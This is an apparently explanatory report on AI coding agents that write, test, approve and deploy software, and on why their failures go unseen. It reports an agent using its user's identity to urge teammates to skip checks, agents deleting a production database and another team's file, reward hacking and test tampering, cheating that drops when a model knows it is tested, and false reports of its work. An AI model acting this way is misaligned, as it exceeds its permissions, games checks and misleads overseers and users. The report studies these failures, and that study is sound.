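# Letting AI agents write, test and deploy software on their own: how failures go unseen in production systems

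## How software reaches users, and how much of the work agents now do

An AI coding agent is a language model (a program that produces text and computer code) run in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run commands, read the results and try again. Companies use these agents to change the software behind shops, banks, games and public services. Engineers use the word "production" for the live copy of the software, which real users and their data depend on, and they keep separate test copies where mistakes do no harm. Early coding tools suggested code, and a person read it, tried it out and released it. Many companies now give agents parts of the reviewing, testing and releasing too, and some let an agent take certain changes all the way from the first edit to production. An error in one of those changes can reach users, for example in a customer's bill, without a person having looked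 at it.

A couple of years ago, AI coding tools mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, according to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code, which can edit files, run tests and submit code largely on its own. In May GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, released an agent that takes an assigned task and returns a finished set of changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the best models fixed about a third in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later. Anthropic has said that its model wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in a recent month. Gradient Institute treats that figure with caution because Anthropic is reporting on itself and has an interest in the story. It also notes that clearly described benchmark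 problems are easier than vague requests in large, undocumented systems.

### One change, from request to live use

Suppose an online shop gives members 10% off and also accepts $10 vouchers. The software currently takes off the percentage first, so a member with a $100 basket and a voucher pays $80. The finance team sends a one-sentence request for the voucher to come off first, which would make the price $81.

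A person or an agent has to find the lines that calculate the price and swap two steps. In this shop, the same lines also handle gift cards. A gift card is money the shop has already received, so it should still be subtracted last. A careless swap also moves the gift card step, and a member who uses a $10 gift card then owes $81 instead of $80.

Testing comes next. A test is a small program that runs the software on a known case and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that a member with a $100 basket and one voucher pays $81. Some tests check a single calculation, while integration tests run several parts together, such as the basket, the price and the payment. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so if none of this shop's tests includes a gift card, they can all pass even when the software handles gift cards incorrectly.

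The author then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, along with the test results. A reviewer who remembers that gift cards share this code will stop the change, but one who doesn't will see a simple replacement with passing tests and approve it. The author then merges the change.

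Deploying means putting the changed version into production. Careful companies use a staged release, in which the new version goes first to a small share of customers (the canary) and to everyone else only if the measurements stay normal. This limits the blast radius, which is how much of the system and how many users one faulty change can affect. The measurements come from telemetry, which is the logs, counts and request traces that a running system produces about itself. A shop would usually measure response times, error counts and completed checkouts. The gift-card fault changes none of these, because pages still load and payments still clear, but for a dollar too much.

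If someone does notice, the usual remedy is rollback, which can return production to its previous version within minutes. But rollback doesn't correct the orders that the faulty version priced. Each one stays in the accounts at the wrong amount until somebody finds it and refunds the customer.

### Authority to write, to test, and to deploy and operate

A company can hand an agent any part of this sequence, and what it loses depends on which part. In the most limited arrangement, the agent is only allowed to write code. It makes the change in a copy, and people test, review and release it. The company loses the thinking that a human author does line by line. A programmer making the discount change might have noticed the words "gift card" a few lines down and asked finance about them. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer is the first person to think about it instead of the second.

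An agent with authority to test may not only run existing tests but also write new ones, alter old ones and decide from the results that the work is finished. The shop then loses an independent statement of what the right answer is. If the agent has misread the request as covering gift cards, it can write a test that expects $81 for a gift-card order, and the test will pass because the code contains the same mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a similar situation, in which the tests pass and a reviewer is looking at a compact set of changes, but it may be unclear from the record whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

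An agent with authority to deploy and operate software can release changes and act on the live system by altering its settings, restarting it, running commands against its database or rolling it back to an earlier version. This removes the person who could have refused a change before it took effect, and the person who would have watched the release and decided whether to reverse it. Some companies replace the approver with an automatic approval system, so changes still need approval but no longer from a person.

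These grants are separate on paper, but their actual limits depend on the permissions of the agent's software account, and overly broad permissions can turn one grant into another. In *Prompt to Prod*, a conference talk about agents at the games platform Roblox, Andrew Swerdlow described a friend at a leading AI laboratory who left an agent working overnight with the friend's own permissions. The agent messaged his teammates under his name, asked them to merge its pull request, and told them they could skip the checks. Nobody had given it authority to approve anything, but it used the authority of someone the team trusted. Roblox has since worked to give agents their own identities so that auditors can tell an agent's messages from an employee's.

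Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without using evidence about one class to judge another. For example, a hundred successful changes to help-page wording would not count towards letting the agent change prices.

### When the bad action has already happened

Most of what people know about the reliability of AI code comes from tools that could only suggest code. Roblox's *How We Doubled AI Code Acceptance* (2026) reports that only around 20% of AI-generated suggestions at the company survived human review, even though half of its engineers had adopted AI assistants. The engineers rated AI's effect on their productivity at 4.02 out of 5 and their confidence in the quality of its code at 3.09. People reject suggestions for reasons of taste as well as for faults, so the 80% rejection rate is not an error rate. The bad suggestions they rejected did no harm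 beyond taking up reviewers' time.

No such pile builds up when an agent has operating authority. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a production database and all of its backups in nine seconds. That was too fast for any reviewer to intervene, and without backups the data could not be restored in the usual way.

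So the same model, with the same error rate, can be harmless as an assistant but dangerous as an operator. Its accuracy as an assistant is a poor guide to its safety as an operator, because accuracy figures don't measure whether anyone can catch a mistake in time or whether the mistake can be undone.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is one that no test, alarm or report reveals to anyone while it is happening. People could see that the database was missing, but the gift card overcharges stay silent until a customer checks the amount and reports the error, and the cost grows with each order until then.

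When a failure goes unseen, it helps to ask whether the logs contained evidence of it. If the shop's logs record the basket, each deduction in sequence, and the final charge, a single query could have found the error from the first wrong order, but nobody ran it. If the logs keep only the final charge and whether the payment succeeded, nobody can use them to tell the wrong orders from the right ones, because $81 is an ordinary charge.

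If a failure went unseen because nobody looked for it, more attention would fix the problem, whether that means more people reading the data, more automatic queries or a better habit of asking. But if the available measurements could not have shown the failure, more attention does not help. The shop has to start recording something new, and the new records will not cover orders it has already priced. A company that responds to every missed fault by assigning someone to watch the dashboards is addressing only the first problem.

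A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that the second problem is common. *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* reports that 51% of enterprises in the survey monitored only the health of their live agents, meaning whether they were up and how requests passed through. Only 23% checked the quality of the answers in real time. The survey covered agents that serve users rather than ship code, but the shop's telemetry had the same gap. Health measurements show that software is running, but not whether its output is right. Even good measurements of each part may miss failures at the boundaries between parts, as Jarmak notes. Engineers call it gray failure when a system is failing its users while its own health checks pass.

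### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

The most direct figures on unreviewed changes come from surveys that VentureBeat ran through the summer of 2026. In the August results, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisation already allowed certain production changes on automated test results alone, with no human review, or was building towards that within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The July figure was 75%.

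The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still building towards this. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Across all 140 August respondents, including the 16% whose organisations deploy no autonomous agents, 27% already allowed changes without review.

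The fall from 75% in July to 56% in August could reflect a change in who answered rather than in what companies do, because each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Between two random samples, a 19-point drop would be more than chance usually produces. The August percentages for agent-deploying organisations rest on about 118 answers, which in a random sample would give the 56% a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), so the margin around the 75% would be at least eight points. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group, against 44% in July. Plumb checked whether this explained the fall and found that the figure also fell among decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%, but other differences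 between the groups could still explain it. A later survey in the series, on a different subject, went to people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, according to Marshall's *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026). It therefore excluded very small firms, where one person may run everything through an agent.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported from the June survey of 157 enterprises that 66% of organisations allow, or are engineering towards, the release of "agent changes" on automated evaluation alone. June's figure may include organisations with no agents, which the later figures of 75% and 56% leave out, so the three do not reliably show a trend. The phrase "agent changes" is also ambiguous, because it could mean changes to an agent or changes made by one. A company that lets a new version of its customer-service chatbot go live once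 it passes its tests could reasonably say yes, without ever letting an agent change the code of its payment system.

The surveys give better evidence of why people hesitate. In June, only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. In August, 61% of organisations that run tests before release reported that, in the previous twelve months, at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers could see. The true figure is probably higher, because respondents can't report failures they didn't notice.

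Other evidence suggests that people still normally check agents' work. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found in its own survey that people verify 69% of the decisions AI agents make, and that 13% of organisations rely only on fully autonomous agents. The survey covered decisions of every kind, including but not limited to software changes. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found that agents work within tight limits wherever mistakes carry consequences. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lorica adds that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

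At the most automated end of the range, Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, runs a system of agents that propose changes to its recommendations, write the production code, release each change to a share of users and judge the outcome. According to *AgentX* (2026), the report by the team that built the system, three such workers turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable releases in three weeks, a rate of less than 3%. Nearly all of the labour is automated, but a change can still be rejected at several points. Each change is judged by live experiments on users, guardrail measurements can veto one that looks successful, and human review remains part of the process.

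### Roblox's route to unreviewed releases

Roblox's platform has about 150 million monthly users and twenty years of accumulated code. In January 2026, the company was still working on getting agents to make suggestions that people would accept. Its engineers had left some 1.7 million review comments on 700,000 pull requests over three years, and the company searched these for rules that its best reviewers kept repeating. One rule was to avoid code that waits for data inside a loop that runs very often. Such code looks correct but slows everything down at Roblox's scale. With these rules and a fuller set of tests for the agents, one agent's acceptance rate rose from about 30% to over 60% across 10,000 pull requests.

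By June the aim had changed, and the team under Swerdlow, a senior director at the company, wanted to go from a written prompt to a live change with no human step. Swerdlow spoke at QCon AI, and the conference programme, *Developer Productivity*, says that AI tools generate more code than ever, but the time it takes to get that code safely into production has not improved. His team chose experiments on the Roblox homepage because an experiment can run on a small population, which limits the harm if something goes wrong.

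Then they counted the human steps in releasing one homepage experiment and found 18. Many of the internal tools involved had no interface that an agent could use, and connecting them took a four-week sprint. A harder problem was that people had been making up for gaps in the release process. Automated test coverage was thin, and integration tests were missing. Some changes skipped the staging copy, where software is tested before production, and those changes had no automatic rollback. Swerdlow's point was that little of the repair work had to do with AI, and that most of it was ordinary engineering the industry had been recommending for twenty years.

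Roblox also had to change its rules. Every code change required a human review, and the policy and compliance staff at first refused to give that up. Swerdlow's team showed them that code authors accepted almost 70% of the AI reviewer's suggestions, compared with 55% of those from human reviewers. Roblox dropped the requirement for some changes, along with a ban on releases during certain hours.

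Roblox computes those percentages by comparing each review comment with the code that finally merges, so they measure how often code authors act on what a reviewer raises. They don't count faults that the reviewer misses, so an AI reviewer could score 70% and still miss many faults. The measure also depends on human authors to decide which comments to accept. An audience member asked what would support confidence in the review once agents both write and review the code. Swerdlow replied that he wasn't sure code review matters in the way it did before. He expected AI to catch bugs and uphold standards as well as people or better, but he said that maintaining people's understanding of the code was a separate problem, still unsolved.

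One reason to push on is speed. A homepage experiment used to take several weeks, though some of that is time the experiment needs to run. Another reason is cost. Roblox was spending heavily on AI and getting productivity gains of 10% to 30%, which did not justify the expense as long as a person had to attend to each step. There are also too few reviewers. Swerdlow argued that if a company produces ten times as much code, the same number of people cannot review it. Jarmak observes that in large organisations review capacity was scarce even before agents began to produce changes. These are strong commercial reasons, but none of them is evidence that reviewers had stopped catching problems.

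Swerdlow said that only a small subset of Roblox's changes now go live unseen, mostly homepage changes and experiments, and that eight or nine other workflows are on the way to automation. The company also uses a model to pick out low-risk pull requests for automatic merging, and he described its risk judgments as pretty good but not always right. He said the median number of new features per engineer had risen 22% in about six months. When an audience member asked whether shipping straight to production had ever caused trouble or lost data, he listed the safeguards and gave no count of incidents.

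## Writing and testing: wrong changes that pass the agent's own checks

When one person writes the code and another writes the tests, a misreading of the requirements by either will often make a test fail, and somebody has to ask who is right. An agent that writes both loses that safeguard because it can repeat the same misreading in the code and the tests.

### What a passing test shows

Suppose the shop's finance team asks for free delivery on orders of $50 or more, with a $5 charge on anything smaller. The team means $50 after vouchers, because that is what the shop receives. The agent reads it as $50 before vouchers. Both readings fit the request. The agent writes the rule and adds four tests.

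| Basket | Voucher | Delivery charge in the agent's test | Delivery charge finance wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | none | $5 | $5 |
| $50 | none | free | free |
| $80 | $10 | free | free |
| $55 | $10 | free | $5 |

All four tests pass, although the last one is wrong. That customer pays $45 for the goods and nothing for delivery. The tests run every line of the new rule, so a code coverage report would show 100%, and they also check the boundary at exactly $50. Another fifty tests based on the same reading would pass too. A colleague in finance would have put $5 in the last row, and the test would have failed, prompting a discussion of what the request meant.

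Even an agent that has understood the request may write tests that check too little. Engineers can measure this by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this with tests that agents write. One of its tasks used paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents, and replaced a function that processes incoming mail with one that does nothing and returns zero. GPT-5.4 had tested a mailbox whose messages the program had already processed. The function should do nothing in that case, so the tests also passed on the broken version. The reference tests used cases with visible effects, such as a mailbox that should shrink from three messages to one. The agents' tests generally covered what a function should do, but rarely what it should leave unchanged. Such tests can miss faults like the gift-card one in the shop's discount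 code, where gift cards should have stayed the same.

Agents also rely on mocks, which are stand-ins that return a fixed answer in place of a real component. A checkout test with a mock payment service that always accepts the payment can't show whether the real service would. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, in real projects, coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks. This probably weakens their tests, though a count of mocks doesn't show how many faults the tests missed.

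When an agent's own test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault. If it chooses wrongly, it may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken test, or discard a valid test and keep faulty code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that alternates between writing tests and code, and reports that in most of the system's failures, the final code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's own. Over several rounds, the code and tests had come to agree more with each other without getting closer to what the project needed.

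### Five attempts and the same wrong change

Whether an agent finished is the easiest thing to measure about it. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested how well finishing predicts that the agent's change is right. Four models each tried 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified five times, with ten reports from each of five Python projects. The submit rate is the share of runs in which the agent handed in a change, and the resolve rate is the share in which that change passed the benchmark's tests.

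| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Tasks with five changes handed in, all wrong | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

GPT-5 has the highest submit rate and Gemini the lowest, yet Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. Gemini often failed by submitting nothing, so a person waiting for the fix would know the bug was still there. Mehta acknowledges that serious leaderboards already report resolve rates. But a company that uses an agent to fix new bugs rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix, so it relies on signals such as whether the run finished.

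A silent semantic failure, in Mehta's definition, is a task on which the agent hands in a well-formed change on all five runs and all five are wrong. The silent semantic failure rate (SSFR) is the share of failed runs that come from such tasks:

SSFR = (number of silent-failure tasks × 5) ÷ (number of runs that did not resolve their task)

GPT-5 failed on 139 of its 250 runs. Its 19 silent-failure tasks, which it failed in all five runs, account for 95 of those failures. That is 68% of its failures and 38% of all its runs. The count leaves out wrong changes on tasks that the model sometimes gets right, but a company that runs the agent only once can't see those either. GPT-5 handed in a change every time, so all 139 failures looked like finished work.

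One of the tasks came from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The library was converting one type of table column into another without telling the user, and the correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. On all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Software projects often warn users before removing something, so the change could look sensible to a reviewer who hadn't thought about whether a warning was the right fix.

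Running the agent again would not have exposed the mistake. On almost every task, a model fixed the bug in either all five runs or none. Mehta also scored how similar the repeated wrong changes were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. GPT-5's wrong changes to the same bug averaged 0.85, against 0.53 for changes to unrelated bugs. When Mehta measured how much their text overlapped, the averages were 0.27 and 0.01. Mehta concludes that the agent rebuilds the same wrong fix each time.

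That comparison is weaker than it looks, because any two attempts at the same bug tend to touch the same lines. GPT-5's changes had an average text overlap of 0.29 across all tasks, including those it got right, so its wrong changes were no more alike than usual. This still counts against treating agreement between runs as a sign of correctness, since GPT-5 seems to repeat itself about as much when it is wrong.

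All four models failed eight of the tasks on every run, and seven tasks were silent failures for at least three of the four. These shared failures limit what a second model can add as a reviewer. Another 16 tasks were silent failures for only one model.

Mehta tried two instructions that might have prevented the misreadings. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing anything. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first, and its resolve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%. An agent that misreads a bug report can state its misreading, or write a test based on it, and carry on. The second instruction did reduce the number of tasks on which GPT-5 failed silently, from 19 to 16. It appeared to help in three projects and hurt in two, but with 50 runs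 per project, a gain of six percentage points is only three runs.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the experiment, and the best now fix about 95% of the full SWE-bench Verified set, so the table is not a reliable guide to current agents. The experiment also covered only Python and used a very simple agent program. Compilers for some other languages check code before it runs and might catch some of these errors.

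### Edits to code that already works

Mehta also tested what agents do when there is nothing to fix. On ten of the tasks, the agent received the original bug report along with code in which the bug was already gone. The right response was to check the code and leave it alone. Every model edited the correct code on most of its 50 runs. GPT-5 left the code alone most often, on 40% of its runs.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 bug reports that the projects had already dealt with. Depending on the model, the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, while others found that it was gone and edited the code anyway. Such reports are common in real projects, and earlier research cited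 in the paper found that duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to edit the code lowered that rate to 36.5%, and telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered it to 47.5%. The rate rose only when the instructions said that making no change was acceptable, reaching 88.5%. More thinking time made no significant difference.

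Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suggest that it comes from training mostly on tasks that require a change. But another of their experiments, in which they applied an ineffective fix to the code in 150 tasks, complicates that explanation. Although the code still needed repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited it in only 29% of cases, and in 19% when told that it could abstain. It had edited fully repaired code in 35% of cases. The 150 tasks were hard ones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model's decision to edit seems to have had little to do with whether the code needed it. Agents change good code too often, and they also accept existing bad fixes too readily.

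A mistaken complaint can set off the same behaviour. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents edited source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received, and sometimes broke working code. Making the agent record which claims it had tested before it replied cut needless edits by 38% to 60%. If a company feeds customer complaints straight to an agent, a customer who misunderstands a correct bill could cause a change to the billing code. Tests that passed before the change may well still pass afterwards, so the error could go unnoticed.

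### How a defect spreads into later work

When agents work unattended, each new piece of work builds on the last, which experiments with single bugs leave out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *FEATUREARC* with ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into two to ten stages, following how the original developers had extended it.

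The agent receives a written specification for one stage, builds that stage and then receives the next specification. After each stage, hidden tests check the new and existing behaviour. The agent never learns the results, and nobody repairs or reverses a failed stage, so any faults remain in the code it builds on. At the end, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

Across the ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of whole features did. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results, passing 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of whole features. GPT-6 Astra passed 67.1% and 37.0%. Two-stage features worked in 44.4% of runs, and features with five or more stages worked in 1.5%.

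Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so some decline was inevitable, but the failures also clustered. Agents got the new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, compared with 22.6% after failing it. Harder tasks can't explain the gap, because it was almost as wide when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). Weak agents alone can't explain it either, since each of the ten agents showed the gap.

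Of the later stages that failed in the recorded trajectories, 72.9% failed at least partly because of an error left over from an earlier stage, and 47.1% failed entirely because of one.

In the shop example, some weeks after the first change to the delivery rule, finance asks for a message on the basket page showing how much more customers must spend to get free delivery. The agent reuses the existing rule, as a good programmer would. A customer with a $55 basket and a $10 voucher is now wrongly told that delivery is free. Finance then asks for a monthly count of orders that qualified, and the agent uses the rule again. The checkout, the message and the count all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Whoever corrects the rule must also find out what else depends on it, and by then the shop has promised free delivery to customers who don't qualify.

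Agents were much better at not breaking what already worked. Among runs whose finished feature worked, only 3.3% had damaged the older behaviour around it. Regression tests, which rerun old checks after every change, guard against that damage, but they offer little protection against a stage that was wrong from the start, because it never had correct behaviour to preserve. Testing only the newest stage also misses failures. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for their last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature.

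In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed in 50 cases and repaired the error in 34 of them, so finding errors was a bigger obstacle than fixing them. Three language models produced the labels behind these figures, and a human check agreed with the labels in 56 of 60 cases. Wang and colleagues did not test human programmers on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether people would notice more errors. In ordinary work, though, colleagues or users usually tell a programmer about a fault, and these agents received no such reports.

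The agents tested their work, but passing their own tests was only weak evidence that the code was right. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when it ended with a failing test. If the previous stage had failed, code that passed the agent's tests was right only 24.5% of the time. When the agent's checks touched every requirement in the specification, 54.9% of stages were right, compared with 42.1% when they touched only some.

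A failing test seldom changed the outcome. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on a problem that existed before it started. Running the same test on the original code is an easy way to check whether the problem was already there, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Many of their explanations may have been true, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test were correct, but the agents mostly had no evidence either way.

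Some of the failures would be noticed quickly in a real project. In 228 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests for new behaviour, the agent's code prevented those tests from compiling, often because a function was missing or took the wrong kind of input. The first colleague who tried to use that function would get an error. The other failures, in which the code runs but gives a wrong answer, are more likely to reach customers.

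### Honest error and gaming the check

All of these failures can happen without the agent deliberately cutting corners. Reward hacking is a different problem, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For example, an agent might weaken a test until its code passes, write code that works only for the values in the test, or report that a check passed without running it.

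An honest misreading and a gamed check can look the same in a pull request. Suppose the shop already has a test that checks that delivery costs $5 for a $55 basket with a $10 voucher. An agent that has misread finance's request may change the expected charge to zero in good faith, because changing behaviour often requires changing tests. An agent that is gaming the check may make the same edit just to get the test to pass. A reviewer would need the agent's trajectory to tell the two apart, and even that may not be enough. A rule against editing tests would prevent both edits, but also legitimate work such as the voucher request, where an expected price of $80 had to become $81.

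The remedies differ as well. A clearer request can prevent a misreading, but it won't stop an agent that understands the request from taking a shortcut. Tests that the agent can't see or edit make shortcuts less useful, and they can also expose misreadings if someone else wrote them. Visible tests can lead an agent to work on passing them instead of doing the job. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library, a set of functions for other programs to use. Agents that could run the grading tests while they worked passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Agents without access to the tests built too little of the library.

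The most recent rates of cheating come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Other results include 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

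A company's choice of model can therefore change the rate almost eightyfold, but small gaps near the top of the ranking mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan counts behavior other than tampering with tests, so the 4.1% is not the share of code changes that come with doctored tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

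A model that rarely cheats can also write faulty code. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely cheats, but half the features it built in FeatureArc did not work. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than any other model in the tracker, but it passed 61.6% of FeatureArc's first stages, close to the average. The tests there were hidden, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

Published rates of cheating may be too low. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same change lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. In other runs, Fable 5.2 said its solutions used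 numbers that differed from those in its code, and the author at first believed it. Such false accounts are more dangerous when the agent is operating a live system. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds because the model that reads the trajectories may miss some cases.

The way agents are set up to work can also raise the rate of cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A company that lets its agents learn from a shared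 record of past changes would have to block cheats and also remove them from that record.

Users report agents tampering with tests much less often than overreaching. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports, reward hacking for 6.0% and tampering with tests for 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and the figure for tests excludes any tampering that users didn't notice. The high share of overeagerness is consistent with the experiments in which agents edited code that needed no change.

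### Whether benchmarks are harder or vaguer than daily work

The evidence suggests that the tasks in these experiments were clearer than usual, though a company that uses agents every day might still object that they were unusually difficult. Human engineers removed underspecified bug reports when they put together SWE-bench Verified. FeatureArc's specifications set out the behaviour, the acceptance criteria and the exact names to use, which is much more detail than finance's single sentence about delivery.

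Wang and colleagues also checked whether their hidden tests demanded things the agents couldn't have known. They examined 60 stages that had failed even though no earlier stage had gone wrong and the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed. For the first result the agent got wrong in each stage, a specification had stated the correct result outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. By this count, the agent could have found the requirement behind each of the 60 failures, but one of the authors made these judgments, so they aren't fully independent.

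The complaint about difficulty is stronger, because the median stage in FeatureArc required changes to 426 lines of source code in the original project, far more than a new delivery rule needs. Agents probably fail much less often on small changes, as the 95% score on SWE-bench Verified suggests. That score may be somewhat too high, though. NIST, the American standards agency, has found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they would not have had in a real setting, and one of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified.

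Daily work also differs in how much people step in. In Tencent's records of its own programmers using AI, 43.5% of sessions included at least one follow-up message. Of the first follow-ups, 30.1% added a constraint and 19.7% clarified a requirement. These messages presumably correct many misreadings, so a benchmark without feedback will exaggerate the failures of an agent that works alongside someone. It is a closer match for an agent that works unattended.

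*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, by Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), provides the best evidence in the agents' favour. They had agents, mainly using Claude Opus 4.8, rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, then fed random input to both the new versions and the human-written originals. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the originals and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. Random input can expose crashes and hangs but not wrong answers from a program that otherwise runs smoothly, so the result is compatible with the failures in FeatureArc.

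Shafique and colleagues also divided the work differently from most of the other experiments. One agent turned the manual into a checklist and a set of tests before any code existed, and added public tests where it could find them. A second agent planned the program and listed every point that the manual omitted or left ambiguous, and a person decided each one. The study didn't test these steps separately, so it can't show which of them helped. In the shop, a list like that could have led someone to ask finance about vouchers before the agent wrote the delivery rule. But the agent would have had to notice that the request could be read in two ways, and it may not notice this if it has already settled on one reading.

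## Approval: who decides that a change may ship

When a faulty change passes its author's tests, the next safeguard is approval, which until recently meant that a colleague read the change. Agents now produce more changes than reviewers can read, so many companies let software approve some of them.

### What review is for, and how volume overwhelms it

According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), reviewers catch defects, make code easier to read and suggest better designs, and programmers take more care when they know a peer will look at their code. Review also spreads knowledge. A colleague who has read the shop's delivery rule may think of it when the next request arrives.

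All of this takes attention, which has grown much more slowly than the amount of code. At Meta, the typical change that people submitted more than doubled in length over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to read. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth to agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

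*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens next. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
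|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written | near 0% | about 90% |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer did this about twice as often as before, while still writing comments in about three reviews a month.

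At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, which made quality appear to hold up. But the number of reverts per developer still rose, because the number of pull requests grew faster than the share fell. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 reverts per developer had risen 1.4 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. The number matters because each bad change can harm users. If 2% of changes are bad, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number of bad ones from 20 to 40.

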